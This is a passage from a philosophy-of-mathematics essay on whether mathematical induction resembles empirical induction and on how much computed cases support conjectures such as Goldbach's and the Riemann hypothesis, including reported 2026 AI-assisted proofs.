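Forty successes proved nothing about the next case because there was no step. The value for *k* + 1 is always 2*k* + 2 more than the value for *k*, but knowing that a number is prime does not tell us whether the number 2*k* + 2 above it is prime too. (Whether such a run of successes is at least some evidence for an unproved conjecture is a separate question.)

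An inductive step can also look valid but fail in one case. A well-known joke proof apparently shows that the horses in any group all have the same colour. This is true of a group of one. Now suppose it is true of every group of *k* horses, and take a group of *k* + 1. Without the first horse, the remaining *k* share a colour, and so do the *k* that remain without the last. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all *k* + 1 have the same colour.

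This works for three horses or more, but when there are two there is no horse in the middle, so the step from 1 to 2 fails. The later steps are valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow without this one. Seeing two horses of different colours is enough to refute the conclusion, and so to show that something is wrong with the argument. It does not count against the rule of induction, which guarantees the conclusion only if the base case and the inductive step are both true.

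### The worry about "and so on"

People often explain the rule by saying that φ(0) and the step give φ(1), that φ(1) and the step give φ(2), and so on. Each inference is ordinary logic, but reaching φ(1,000,000) takes a million of them, and no finite number of them covers every number. Rips and Asmuth consider the suspicion that a proof by induction is therefore only a promise to keep making these inferences, and that it should raise our confidence without settling the matter.

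We can sometimes prove a statement for each particular number without being able to prove it for all numbers. The axioms for addition include *x* + 0 = *x*, but not 0 + *x* = *x*. We can easily prove the second equation for any particular number. For 1, the proof is that 0 + S(0) = S(0 + 0) = S(0). But Buss (2016), in *Nelson's Formalist Approach to Feasible Arithmetic and the Foundations of Mathematics*, points out that we cannot prove it for every *x* from the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication unless we add induction.

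We can see why by including two extra objects, *p* and *q*, alongside 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each is its own successor. Adding an ordinary number to either of them leaves it unchanged, adding *p* to anything gives *q*, and adding *q* to anything gives *p*. All the axioms for successor and addition are true of this larger collection. For example, *x* + S(*p*) and S(*x* + *p*) are both *q*, as axiom 4 requires. But 0 + *p* is *q*, so 0 + *x* = *x* is false when *x* is *p*.

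Induction fails for this collection because 0 + *x* = *x* is true of 0, and is true of each element's successor whenever it is true of the element, but is not true of *p*. Adopting induction as an axiom therefore rules out extra elements such as *p*. Rips and Asmuth describe induction similarly, as a principle that the only natural numbers are 0 and those we can reach from 0 by taking successors.

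They also note that nobody who proves the sum formula works through φ(1), φ(2) and φ(3). The chain of inferences therefore cannot support the conclusion the way observed swans support a generalisation about swans. At most it reminds people how the numbers are arranged.

### Deriving the rule from a definition

If induction only says which things are natural numbers, it may follow from a definition of "natural number". Frege gave such a definition in 1884, and the German mathematician Richard Dedekind published a similar one in 1888.

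A set is inductive if it contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Frege's idea, in terms of sets, was that a natural number is anything that belongs to every inductive set. The collection with the strays is inductive, but it is still inductive without them, so the strays are not natural numbers. Now suppose we have proved the base case and the step for some property φ.

1. By definition, a thing is a natural number if and only if it belongs to every inductive set.
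2. Let *M* be the set of natural numbers that have φ.
3. 0 belongs to every inductive set, so it is a natural number. By the base case it has φ, so 0 is in *M*.
4. Suppose that *k* is in *M*. Then *k* belongs to every inductive set, and so does *k* + 1, which is therefore a natural number. By the step, *k* + 1 has φ. So *k* + 1 is in *M*.
5. By lines 3 and 4, *M* is an inductive set.
6. Let *n* be any natural number. By line 1 it belongs to every inductive set, so it is in *M*.
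7. So every natural number has φ.

The derivation is seven lines long however large the numbers are, and it does not contain the phrase "and so on". Boolos and Heck report in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik §§82–83* Frege's claim that only a definition of this kind makes it possible to reduce the inference from *n* to *n* + 1 to general laws of logic.

Line 2 assumes more than it seems to, because it has to use the phrase "natural number" to specify *M*. If *M* were the set of all things that have φ, whether or not they are numbers, we would need the step for all things, but mathematicians prove it only for numbers. Line 1 explains "natural number" by referring to all inductive sets, and *M* turns out to be one of them. Heck shows in *Is Frege's Definition of the Ancestral Adequate?* that if we forbid sets specified in this way, Frege's definition yields only a weaker rule. Frege seems to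 have overlooked the difference in 1884 but explained it in a later book.

The definition also leaves open whether there are infinitely many numbers. Frege thought it obvious that nobody could establish this by empirical means. Dedekind tried to prove that infinite sets exist by arguing that, for every thought he had, he could also think that it was one of his thoughts. Boolos and Heck call this proof notorious. Most mathematicians now take the existence of an inductive set as an axiom.

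### Poincaré's appeal to the mind

Poincaré did not believe that logic could justify mathematical induction. In *Science and Hypothesis*, he called the usual derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 a verification and not a proof, because it only translates some definitions into others. Logic can verify a theorem this way for 6 or any other chosen number, but verifying it for all numbers would take infinitely many steps. Experiments cannot justify induction either, since they can confirm it only for a limited range of numbers, such as the first hundred.

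Poincaré concluded that the rule of mathematical induction is, in Kant's terms, synthetic and a priori. A synthetic truth does not follow from logic and definitions alone, and people can know an a priori truth without relying on experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Poincaré's Philosophy of Mathematics* notes that Poincaré explicitly defended Kant but did not base arithmetic on our awareness of time.

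He based it on the mind's knowledge that it can conceive of repeating an act indefinitely once the act is possible. He saw a "striking analogy" between mathematical induction and induction in physics, but also an essential difference. Physicists rely on an order in the universe, which is outside us and might not hold, while mathematicians, he thought, rely only on a property of the mind itself.

As a claim about psychology, Poincaré's claim could be refuted empirically, and it would be false if it meant that anyone could actually go on for ever, since people get tired and die. Poincaré presumably meant that nothing in the idea of repeating an act limits the number of repetitions. That is plausible, but it concerns the idea of a sequence, which Frege was trying to define, and not anyone's mental powers.

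Poincaré also warned that restating the rule in other words does not justify it. For instance, one can replace it with the principle that if any natural numbers have a certain property, there is a smallest one that has it. Suppose the sum formula failed for some numbers, and let *m* be the smallest. By the base case, *m* is not 0, so the formula holds for *m* − 1. By the step, it then also holds for *m*, which contradicts the assumption that it fails there.

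He was right that this principle needs justification as much as the original rule does. But Rips and Asmuth observe that it looks much less like empirical induction. Since the two are equivalent, the original rule's resemblance to an inference from observed swans is probably a matter of wording.

### Is the definition circular?

Frege defined the natural numbers by referring to all inductive sets, one of which is the set of natural numbers. Logicians call a definition impredicative if it refers to a collection that contains the thing being defined. Poincaré and Russell thought such definitions were viciously circular. To find out whether something is a natural number, it seems, we must check whether it belongs to every inductive set, including the set of natural numbers, but whether it belongs to that set is what we wanted to find out. The philosopher Benno Kerry had already made a similar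 complaint about Frege.

In practice we can often avoid the check, because any inductive set contains 0, so it contains 1, so it contains 2, and therefore 2 is a natural number. Frank Ramsey gave a more general reply, which Smith (2010) recounts in *Induction and Predicativity*. Ramsey pointed out that "the tallest man in the room" also refers to a group that includes the man it picks out. This is harmless because the men are in the room whether or not anyone describes them. Frege's definition is harmless too if sets exist whether or not anyone defines them, but it is circular if a set exists only once someone has defined it.

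Smith does not think people need Frege's definition to understand numbers. They learn to count, see that they can always add one more, and grasp that zero and its successors are the only numbers. Someone who understands this will accept induction for any clear condition, without having a view about the totality of sets or properties.

The philosophers Charles Parsons and Michael Dummett thought that some circularity remains, because the condition may itself refer to all numbers, as "larger than every number whose square is 2" does. Smith answers that such a condition refers to a collection of numbers, not to a collection of properties that includes the property of being a number. But he concedes that understanding the more complicated conditions involves thinking of all the numbers at once, as a completed totality. If someone doubts that this makes sense, he sees no way to persuade them without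 assuming that it does.

Poincaré also objected that logic itself relies on induction, because to say exactly what a formula or a proof is, we have to describe how people build longer ones from shorter ones, step by step. Heck replies that we can think with symbols without thinking about them. If I infer that the pond will freeze from "It is below zero" and "If it is below zero, the pond will freeze", those two beliefs justify my conclusion without a theory of formulas.

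### Nelson's counting numbers

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, was not persuaded by defences of this kind. Buss quotes his objections to two ways of justifying induction. One is to justify it "from below", by saying that every number is one of 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so forth, but for Nelson this describes where our idea of number comes from and does not justify a rule in a formal system. The other is to justify it "from above", by defining numbers as the things for which induction holds, but that definition is impredicative.

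In *Completed versus Incomplete Infinity in Arithmetic*, Nelson introduced "counting numbers" to see how far one can get without full induction. He assumed only that 0 is a counting number and that the successor of a counting number is one too. He did not assume that every number is a counting number.

Nelson objected that the natural argument for calling 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits, a counting number is circular. The argument is that we can reach it from 0 by adding 1 exactly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ times. But steps are counted with counting numbers, he objected, so we can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of them only if 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is a counting number.

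Nelson found a way around this. He called a number *x* additive if adding it to any counting number gives a counting number. If *x* and *z* are additive, so is their sum. For any counting number *y*, *y* + *x* is a counting number, so (*y* + *x*) + *z* is too, and this equals *y* + (*x* + *z*). He then defined multiplicative numbers in a similar way and proved that the product of two multiplicative numbers is also multiplicative. Since 2 is multiplicative, we can square it sixteen times to reach 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which must therefore be a counting number.

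This method does not work for powers. The proofs for sums and products rely on being able to move the brackets, but moving them can change the value of a power. For example, (2²)³ is 64, while 2^(2³) is 256. Nelson therefore saw no reason to believe that raising one counting number to the power of another always gives a counting number. In *Warning Signs of a Possible Collapse of Contemporary Mathematics*, he compared the usual justification to hanging a weight in midair from a hook, which hangs from another hook, and so on for ever.

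Because of his caution, there is no proof in Nelson's arithmetic that for every *n* there is a number above 0 that is divisible by every number from 1 to *n*. Ordinary induction proves this easily. The number 1 works for *n* = 1, and multiplying a number that works for *n* by *n* + 1 gives one that works for *n* + 1. Nelson did keep a good deal, including induction for conditions that refer only to numbers below a stated limit.

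Buss mentions the common criticism that Nelson's own definitions are impredicative, since "additive" refers to all counting numbers. Buss thinks Nelson would have answered that he was claiming only that his system was consistent if a very weak arithmetic was, not that any of it was true of anything. This answer is coherent, but few mathematicians share Nelson's view that truth is irrelevant to their subject.

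The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could make 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ pencil strokes. This limit refutes only the applied claim that people can write any number as a row of strokes. It does not support Nelson's position, because the Peano axioms do not imply that every number can be physically written out.

Nelson suspected that full induction leads to a contradiction, but he never found a number for which a correctly proved theorem fails. Baez (2011) reported in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that Nelson had announced a proof of the contradiction, which he soon withdrew.

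### Arbitrary numbers and examples

The inductive step might still involve an inference from examples, since we argued about a number *k* and drew a conclusion about all numbers. The psychologist Leslie Smith, who studied how children reason about arithmetic, described mathematical induction as an inference from some particular number to any number.

Rips and Asmuth reply that this describes a different rule, universal generalisation, which people use in almost all of algebra. If we can prove something about *k* without assuming anything special about *k*, it holds for every number. The word "arbitrary" makes this easy to confuse with generalising from a single example. Suppose I pick an arbitrary number, say 7. The numbers from 0 to 7 add up to 28, and 7 × 8/2 is also 28, so I conclude that the sum formula holds for every number. Here "arbitrary" means only that I might as well have picked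 another number, whereas in the real proof *k* stands for any number.

One can tell the difference by reading the proof. If any line had used the fact that *k* is odd, the conclusion would cover only odd numbers. The calculation for 7 uses facts about 7 in every line, and any particular number may have a peculiarity that affects the result, as 40 does for *n*² + *n* + 41.

Many people do not see the difference. In one experiment that Rips and Asmuth describe, Eliaser asked undergraduates at Northwestern University to prove simple statements about numbers. Half of these were universal, such as the statement that the square of an odd multiple of 5 is never divisible by 2. One student wrote that 5² is 25 and 15² is 225, that neither is divisible by 2, and "Therefore shown." (A real proof writes the odd multiple as 5(2*m* + 1). Its square is 100*m*² + 100*m* + 25, which is always odd.)

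Only 41% of the students first tried algebra on the universal statements, although a later test showed that nearly all of them could use it. Another 33% gave several examples, and 17% gave one. Eliaser then asked a new group to rate finished arguments on a four-point scale, so that they did not have to find a proof themselves. For universal statements, the new group rated arguments from several examples above correct algebraic proofs.

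Martin and Harel asked people training to be primary school teachers to rate arguments from 1 (not a proof) to 4 (a mathematical proof). Some of the arguments were for the statement that if *a* divides *b* and *b* divides *c*, then *a* divides *c*. The table shows the share who gave a 4.

| Argument | Rated as a proof |
|---|---|
| The correct general proof | 28% |
| The reasoning of that proof, carried out for 4, 8 and 24 | 22% |
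| A simple example, such as 12, 36 and 360 | 39% |
| An example with large, random-looking numbers, such as 49, 98 and 1176 | 38% |

The results in geometry were more encouraging. Koedinger and Anderson asked students whether certain conclusions had to follow from given facts, and showed each student one of two diagrams. The students were right about 68% of the time. When a proof existed, they did better if it was easy, which suggests that they were looking for proofs. But they said yes more often when the diagram happened to show both the given facts and the conclusion. Koedinger and Anderson think that students fell back on the diagram when they could not find a proof.

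Rips and Asmuth doubt that people have only one method, searching for counterexamples until they give up. They think this account fits the geometry results badly, because students would then begin with the diagram and not with a proof. They add that such a search never ends for a claim about all numbers, so it could never prove one. In an earlier experiment, Rips had one group judge whether arguments were valid and another judge how strongly the premises supported the conclusions. The two groups sometimes ranked the same pair of arguments in opposite orders, which would be odd if everyone were using a single scale.

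I find this persuasive as psychology, although the experiments with students mostly tested universal generalisation, not mathematical induction. The experiments matter less for the question of falsification, because they show only that people can misjudge proofs.

### Complete and incomplete induction

Fulda thinks that philosophers have separated mathematical and empirical induction too sharply. He quotes a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who wrote that "there is no such kinship" between them and that the name "mathematical induction" is unfortunate. Fulda replies that older authors aptly called empirical induction "incomplete" and mathematical induction "complete". A scientist examines some cases and guesses that the rest are alike. Nobody can directly examine every case in an infinite set, and Fulda regards mathematical induction as the way to cover them all.

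This describes quite well how mathematicians often work. Someone who adds up the first few odd numbers gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, guesses that the sums are always squares, and then proves it by induction. But checking more cases does not bring the proof closer. Checking that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime in forty cases did not supply an inductive step, while the proof of the sum formula needed only the case of 0 in addition to its inductive step.

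Cohen and Nagel's own example suggests a better comparison. They considered the claim that all presidents of the United States had been Protestants, which was true in 1934. Checking every president from Washington onwards proves the claim deductively, but only with the additional premise that these are all the presidents there have been. John F. Kennedy's election in 1960 refuted any inference that presidents would always be Protestants, but not the original conclusion, which was about presidents up to 1934.

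Mathematical induction has a premise of the same kind, namely that the only natural numbers are 0 and its successors. So Fulda is right that mathematical induction resembles a complete survey. But a complete survey is a deductive argument, and the resemblance does not extend to the zoologists' inference about mammals.

### What could count against the rule

An everyday observation can appear to refute mathematical induction. Zero grains of sand do not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. By induction, no number of grains makes a heap, yet we see heaps of sand on building sites.

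Giving up induction would not solve this puzzle. Ten thousand ordinary inferences, one for each grain, lead from the same premises to the conclusion that ten thousand grains are not a heap. The trouble must lie in the premises, perhaps because "heap" has no sharp boundary.

The same is true of any exception found by calculation. Suppose we had proved a base case and a step, and then found that the number 1,000 lacked the property. A thousand ordinary inferences lead from 0 to 1,000 without the induction rule, so at least one of the base case, the step and the calculation would have to be wrong. We would look for the mistake there, as we did with the horses.

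An exception would therefore have to be something that we cannot reach from 0, like the strays *p* and *q*. The definition of the natural numbers excludes these from the start, along with every other stray that anyone might invent. So I am not monster-barring like Delta, who added a new condition each time a new solid turned up. Smith similarly argues that to describe strays at all, one has to say how they differ from 0 and its successors. Induction applies to that difference as well, so no natural number is a stray.

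Other considerations could count against the rule. Rips and Asmuth allow that it, like any axiom, may gain some support from its usefulness in proving theorems, and it could presumably lose that support. Doubts about impredicative definitions weaken one way of justifying it. The most serious problem would be a contradiction derived from the Peano axioms, a logical falsifier in Lakatos's sense. Mathematicians might then restrict induction, as Nelson wanted, and many theorems about all numbers would lose their proofs. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 would be unaffected because it does not use induction.

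## What calculated cases show about an unproved conjecture

A proof by mathematical induction covers every natural number. Without a proof, mathematicians can still check numbers one at a time. In 1742, after a letter from Christian Goldbach, Euler conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7 and 28 is 5 + 23. Anyone who doubts this can pick an even number and look for two primes that add up to it, much as someone who doubts that all swans are white can look at swans. How much one result can settle depends on the logical form of the conjecture.

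### Which conjectures a single number can refute

Goldbach's conjecture has the same form as "All swans are white." It is a universal statement, and a finite calculation decides each case. To test 28, we subtract the primes up to 14. Subtracting 2 leaves 26 and subtracting 3 leaves 25, neither of which is prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is. If none of the subtractions had left a prime, 28 would have refuted the conjecture.

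A number is perfect if its smaller divisors add up to it, as 1 + 2 + 3 makes 6 and 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 makes 28. "There is an odd perfect number" is an existential claim, like "There are white ravens," so a single number could verify it but not refute it. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, cites a result of Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao that any odd perfect number must be greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which still leaves infinitely many candidates. Unlike people looking for ravens, mathematicians might refute the claim by proving that no odd number can be perfect.

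Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs, which means that above every number there is another pair. Finding a new pair does not verify this, because it might be the last, and a long search without a new pair does not refute it, because the next one might be further on. Similarly, curing one patient does not establish that every poison has an antidote, and failing to find an antidote to arsenic does not refute it.

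A conjecture can contain the words "for every" and "there is" without belonging to this class. Legendre's conjecture says that for every positive whole number *N* there is a prime between *N*² and (*N* + 1)². Each case requires only a finite search, such as between 100 and 121 for *N* = 10, so one failure would refute the conjecture.

A single number could refute a bolder claim about twin primes, such as that for every *n* above 5, there is a pair whose smaller member lies between *n* and 2*n*. (This is false for *n* = 5, since no pair begins with 6, 7, 8 or 9.) The bolder claim implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the twin prime conjecture may still be true even if some *n* refutes the bolder claim. Similarly, the claim that hafnium exists became testable as part of Bohr's theory.

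### Conjectures that failed after long runs of success

According to Paseau, computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. They found no counterexample in these roughly two billion billion cases.

In 1919 George Pólya made a conjecture that also passed its early tests. He proposed that for every *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12, or 2 × 2 × 3, has three. Up to 10 there is a tie, because 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number of prime factors and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number. Of the numbers up to 20, twelve have an odd number and eight have an even number.

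The even group does not lead until *n* reaches 906,150,257, where it is ahead by 453,075,129 to 453,075,128. Brian Haselgrove had proved in 1958 that the conjecture must fail somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found this smallest failure in 1980. Someone who tested one number a second, starting at 2, would find no failure for more than 28 years.

In 1897 Franz Mertens published a related conjecture after calculating every case up to 10,000. It leaves out all numbers divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 12, which is divisible by 4. Each remaining number counts as "heads" if it has an even number of prime factors and "tails" if it has an odd number. Mertens conjectured that for every *n* above 1, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails up to *n* is less than √*n*. Up to 17 there are five heads (1, 6, 10, 14 and 15) and seven tails (the primes). The difference is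 2, and √17 is about 4.1.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted this conjecture in 1985. They proved that the difference is sometimes greater than 1.06 times √*n*, but they did not identify a specific *n* where this happens. Later calculations found no exception up to 10¹⁶. The conjecture is a checkable universal statement, so a computer that tried the numbers in order would eventually reach an exception, but perhaps not in any practical amount of time.

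Ornithologists would find it hard to refute "All swans are white" in this way, by showing that a black one must exist somewhere. They would need another theory about swans, and that theory could be wrong. Odlyzko and te Riele needed only the usual axioms and a large calculation.

### Ten trillion zeros

Mathematicians collected even more impressive evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function are the complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part, at which the function equals 0. Some are the negative even integers. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that all the others "very likely" have real part ½, and so lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how the primes are distributed, so much of number theory depended on whether he was right.

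In *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, the philosopher Franklin lists how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function people had found on the critical line. Jørgen Gram found 15 in 1903, and Edward Titchmarsh had 1,041 by 1936. Derrick Lehmer reached 25,000 with an electronic computer in 1956, and Xavier Gourdon reached ten trillion in 2004. Franklin calls this "one of the largest inductions in the world".

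There were reasons for caution, however. Lehmer's and later calculations found near misses, where the hypothesis almost failed, including an extremely close one near the 13,400,000th zero. There was also a bad precedent involving a well-known formula that estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. For *x* = 1,000,000, the true count is 78,498 and the estimate is about 130 too high. The estimate had been too high in every case anyone had calculated, and many people thought it always would be, until John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. According to plusbeauxjours' web page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which gives the papers behind the current figures, the estimate is never too low up to 10¹⁹ but is too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

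The mathematician Harold Edwards concluded from such facts that the computed zeros no longer counted as evidence. Franklin thought this went too far, because it was unclear how relevant Littlewood's result was to the hypothesis.

Franklin also describes evidence that does not come from calculated cases, an argument by Arnaud Denjoy that uses the same heads and tails as Mertens's conjecture. When someone tosses a fair coin *n* times, the difference between heads and tails is typically around √*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference in Mertens's sequence grows more slowly than any power of *n* above √*n*, such as *n*⁰·⁵¹. If the sequence behaves like coin tosses, the hypothesis is true. The sequence is not random, since the factors of each number are fixed, but it has no obvious pattern. Mertens's conjecture is stronger than the Riemann hypothesis, so refuting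 the conjecture did not refute the hypothesis.

Mathematicians also proved parts of the hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* announced that the AI model Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. That share includes infinitely many zeros, far more than the ten trillion Gourdon checked, but the result still allowed for infinitely many exceptions.

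Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he found "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. There was no version for human readers because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement (Lean community blog, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

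It may not be obvious that one number could have refuted a hypothesis about complex zeros, but Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it could. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the divisors of *n*, including *n* itself, and let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n* from 1 upwards,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + exp(*H*) log(*H*),

where exp and log are the exponential function and the natural logarithm. For *n* = 12:

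1. The divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28.
2. *H* is about 3.103.
3. exp(*H*) is about 22.27 and log(*H*) is about 1.132, so their product is about 25.22.
4. The right-hand side is therefore about 28.32.

So 12 passes, but only by about 0.3. It comes close to the bound because it has many divisors for its size. The next number, 13, has only the divisors 1 and 13, which add up to 14, while the bound rises to about 31.

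Before November 2026, anyone who found an *n* with too large a sum of divisors would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis. People can still calculate the sum for any *n*, but the theorem now implies that it will not be too large.

### Are the checked numbers a biased sample?

The computed zeros turned out to be a good guide, but the first 906 million cases of Pólya's conjecture were misleading. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that checked cases alone should not count as evidence for a general claim in arithmetic. Every number that anyone has checked is small, because only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger. Size also affects a number's properties. For example, the claim that every number is less than 10¹⁹ holds for every number checked in the Goldbach record, but nobody regards this as evidence for the claim.

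Frege had raised a similar worry. Baker concluded, in words that Paseau quotes, that mathematicians should not "give weight to enumerative induction per se", and that in general they do not. (Enumerative induction means generalising from a list of cases.)

Europeans in 1600 had a biased sample of swans for a comparable reason. They had seen only white swans because the black ones lived in Australia. They could correct the bias by sailing there, but a computer can check only numbers that are small in Baker's sense, however long it runs.

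Paseau replies that for some conjectures the bias is toward the cases most likely to fail. There are two ways to write 10 as a sum of two primes (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), six ways to write 100, and at least 500 ways to write an even number near 100,000. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be an even number with no such sum, so it is most likely to be small. Paseau compares the conjecture to a climber who has got past the steepest part of the mountain.

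A rough calculation supports this. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primes were scattered at random with this frequency, *N* would be the sum of two primes in about *N*/(2 (ln *N*)²) ways. At the end of the checked range, where *N* is 4 × 10¹⁸, this comes to about 10¹⁵ ways, so it would be extraordinary if the next even number had none.

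Popper wanted scientists to test a theory where it was most likely to fail, and on this account Goldbach's conjecture was most likely to fail among the small even numbers. But part of the reason for believing this is that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes has increased in the cases people have calculated, which are all small. Paseau accepts that this reasoning is circular, but thinks the circularity is harmless for anyone who already gives calculated cases some weight. Baker gives them no weight on their own, so a reply to him has to rely mostly on the estimate from the frequency of primes.

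Paseau mentions odd perfect numbers as a contrasting example, because there are specific reasons to think small numbers are easy cases for the conjecture that none exist. The absence of a small odd perfect number is therefore weaker evidence for that conjecture than the absence of a small counterexample is for Goldbach's.

Something similar was true of Pólya's conjecture. The lead of one group over the other, divided by √*n*, behaves roughly like the sum of infinitely many waves around an average that favours the odd group. The even group can take the lead only when enough of the waves rise together, which takes a long time to happen. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures would each imply that the zeta zeros satisfy infinitely many exact relations that nobody had reason to expect. Mathematicians who knew this had grounds to doubt the conjectures while calculations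 still agreed with them.

This fits Paseau's second reply, that mathematicians rarely have only a list of cases. They can also look at what a conjecture implies. Goldbach's implies that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes, since subtracting 3 leaves an even number that is at least 4. Harald Helfgott proved this consequence in 2013. Goldbach's conjecture also implies that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, because a prime has exactly one. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that an OpenAI model proved this in September 2026, when Goldbach's conjecture was still open.

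Confirming one consequence of a conjecture does not prove the conjecture, but it rules out one way it could be false. Mathematicians have also proved that any exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture become a smaller and smaller proportion of the even numbers. This does not rule out infinitely many exceptions, since square numbers thin out in the same way and there are infinitely many of them.

In his third reply, Paseau defines v(*n*) as the strength of the evidence from the cases 0 to *n*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes only that each further case increases v(*n*).

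1. Then v(*n*) always increases but never exceeds 1.
2. An increasing sequence with an upper bound has a limit, so v(*n*) approaches some number *l*, which is greater than 0.
3. For any small amount, there is therefore a number *N* beyond which all further cases together add less than that amount.
4. So an initial run of cases supplies nearly all the support that cases can ever give.

The argument does not establish how long the initial run of cases has to be, which weakens its apparent implication that having only small cases is no great handicap. Suppose that *k* successful cases give support of *k*/(*k* + 10⁴⁰⁰). Each case adds support and the limit is 1, as Paseau requires, but after all the cases of Goldbach's conjecture that computers have checked, the support is still practically zero. Someone who shares Baker's doubts could accept every step of the argument and still say that too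 few cases have been checked. Paseau allows that the argument works against some sceptics but not others.

Franklin notes that mathematics supervisors have to choose problems that a doctoral student can probably solve in three years, and that some supervisors are consistently better at this than others. Franklin infers from this that evidence can make it objectively reasonable to believe an unproved statement, and that mathematics is therefore partly "an experimental science".

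Calculated cases can give a conjecture a modest kind of justification, though one could object that they only help mathematicians find results and that proof alone justifies them. A supervisor who tells a student to try to prove a conjecture, and not to waste three years looking for a counterexample, needs some reason to think the conjecture true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* discusses the distinction between finding and justifying results, and quotes Pólya's remark that mathematics "in the making" looks like an experimental science.

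It is harder to say what this kind of support consists in. Franklin points out that it cannot depend on nature being fairly regular, as people often suppose generalising from observed swans does, because mathematics would be the same in a chaotic universe. He concludes that the support must be a matter of logic. But if Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms, the standard rules of probability give it probability 1, given those axioms, before anyone has checked any cases. To say that checking raised someone's confidence from 60% to 90%, we need rules for people who have not yet seen everything their axioms imply. Franklin admits that it is awkward to explain how support short of proof can hold between necessary truths.

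The philosopher Brown (2020), in *Legitimate Mathematical Methods*, supports Franklin's side with a thought experiment in which an omniscient and truthful goddess tells physicists that the basic principles of quantum mechanics are true. The physicists would try to deduce as much as possible from these principles, but they would still do experiments to answer questions they could not settle by deduction. Brown argues that mathematicians, who already think the Peano axioms are certain, should likewise accept other kinds of evidence where they have no proof.

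Brown applies this to twin primes. If the primes were random, a number near *n* and the number 2 above it would both be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)². Over all *n*, these probabilities add up to infinity, so we should expect infinitely many pairs. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, and there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Brown acknowledges that one has to adjust the model for facts like this. The adjusted model agrees very well with the counts of twin primes, but the adjustment required an existing proof that no even number above 2 is prime.

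Brown is right that certainty about the axioms is no reason to ignore other evidence. But physicists can learn facts from an experiment that do not follow from the goddess's principles, such as how many electrons are in a particular box, whereas a calculation in arithmetic shows only what already follows from the axioms.

### Is a calculation an observation or a proof?

In 1769 Euler conjectured, among other things, that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with an example that they had found by computer:

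27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides are 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin's article was only two sentences long.

One can regard this as an observation, because nobody deduced the four numbers from a general theory. A computer searched for them and printed them at a particular place and time, and people read the result. The case is even stronger for Pólya's conjecture, because no human has factorised the first 906 million numbers. People who believe in the exception are relying on the machine's circuits and the competence of its programmers, which are empirical matters. A faulty chip could have produced the wrong answer.

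But one can also prove the equation from the basic axioms for addition and multiplication, without induction, by writing out each multiplication and addition in the same kind of steps that prove 2 + 2 = 4. The proof would be tedious, and for Pólya's number far too long for anyone to read, but it would be finite. Every counterexample to a checkable universal statement has a finite proof of this kind.

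The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ refutes Euler's conjecture. "This computer has just printed 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144" is a basic statement in Popper's sense, but it does not contradict the conjecture, which is not about computers. The printout is evidence for the equation only if the computer was working properly, but anyone can check the equation by hand without relying on that assumption.

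A calculation can also be exact in a way that a measurement cannot. A rod measured as half a metre long may really be slightly longer or shorter. But mathematicians who computed zeta zeros up to a certain height proved that their real parts were exactly ½, not just very close to it. Along the vertical line where the real part is ½, the zeta function corresponds to a simpler function with real values. Wherever this function changes sign, it must pass through 0, so the zeta function has a zero exactly on the line. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to the same height. When the number of sign changes matched that total, it followed that no zero up to that height lay off the line.

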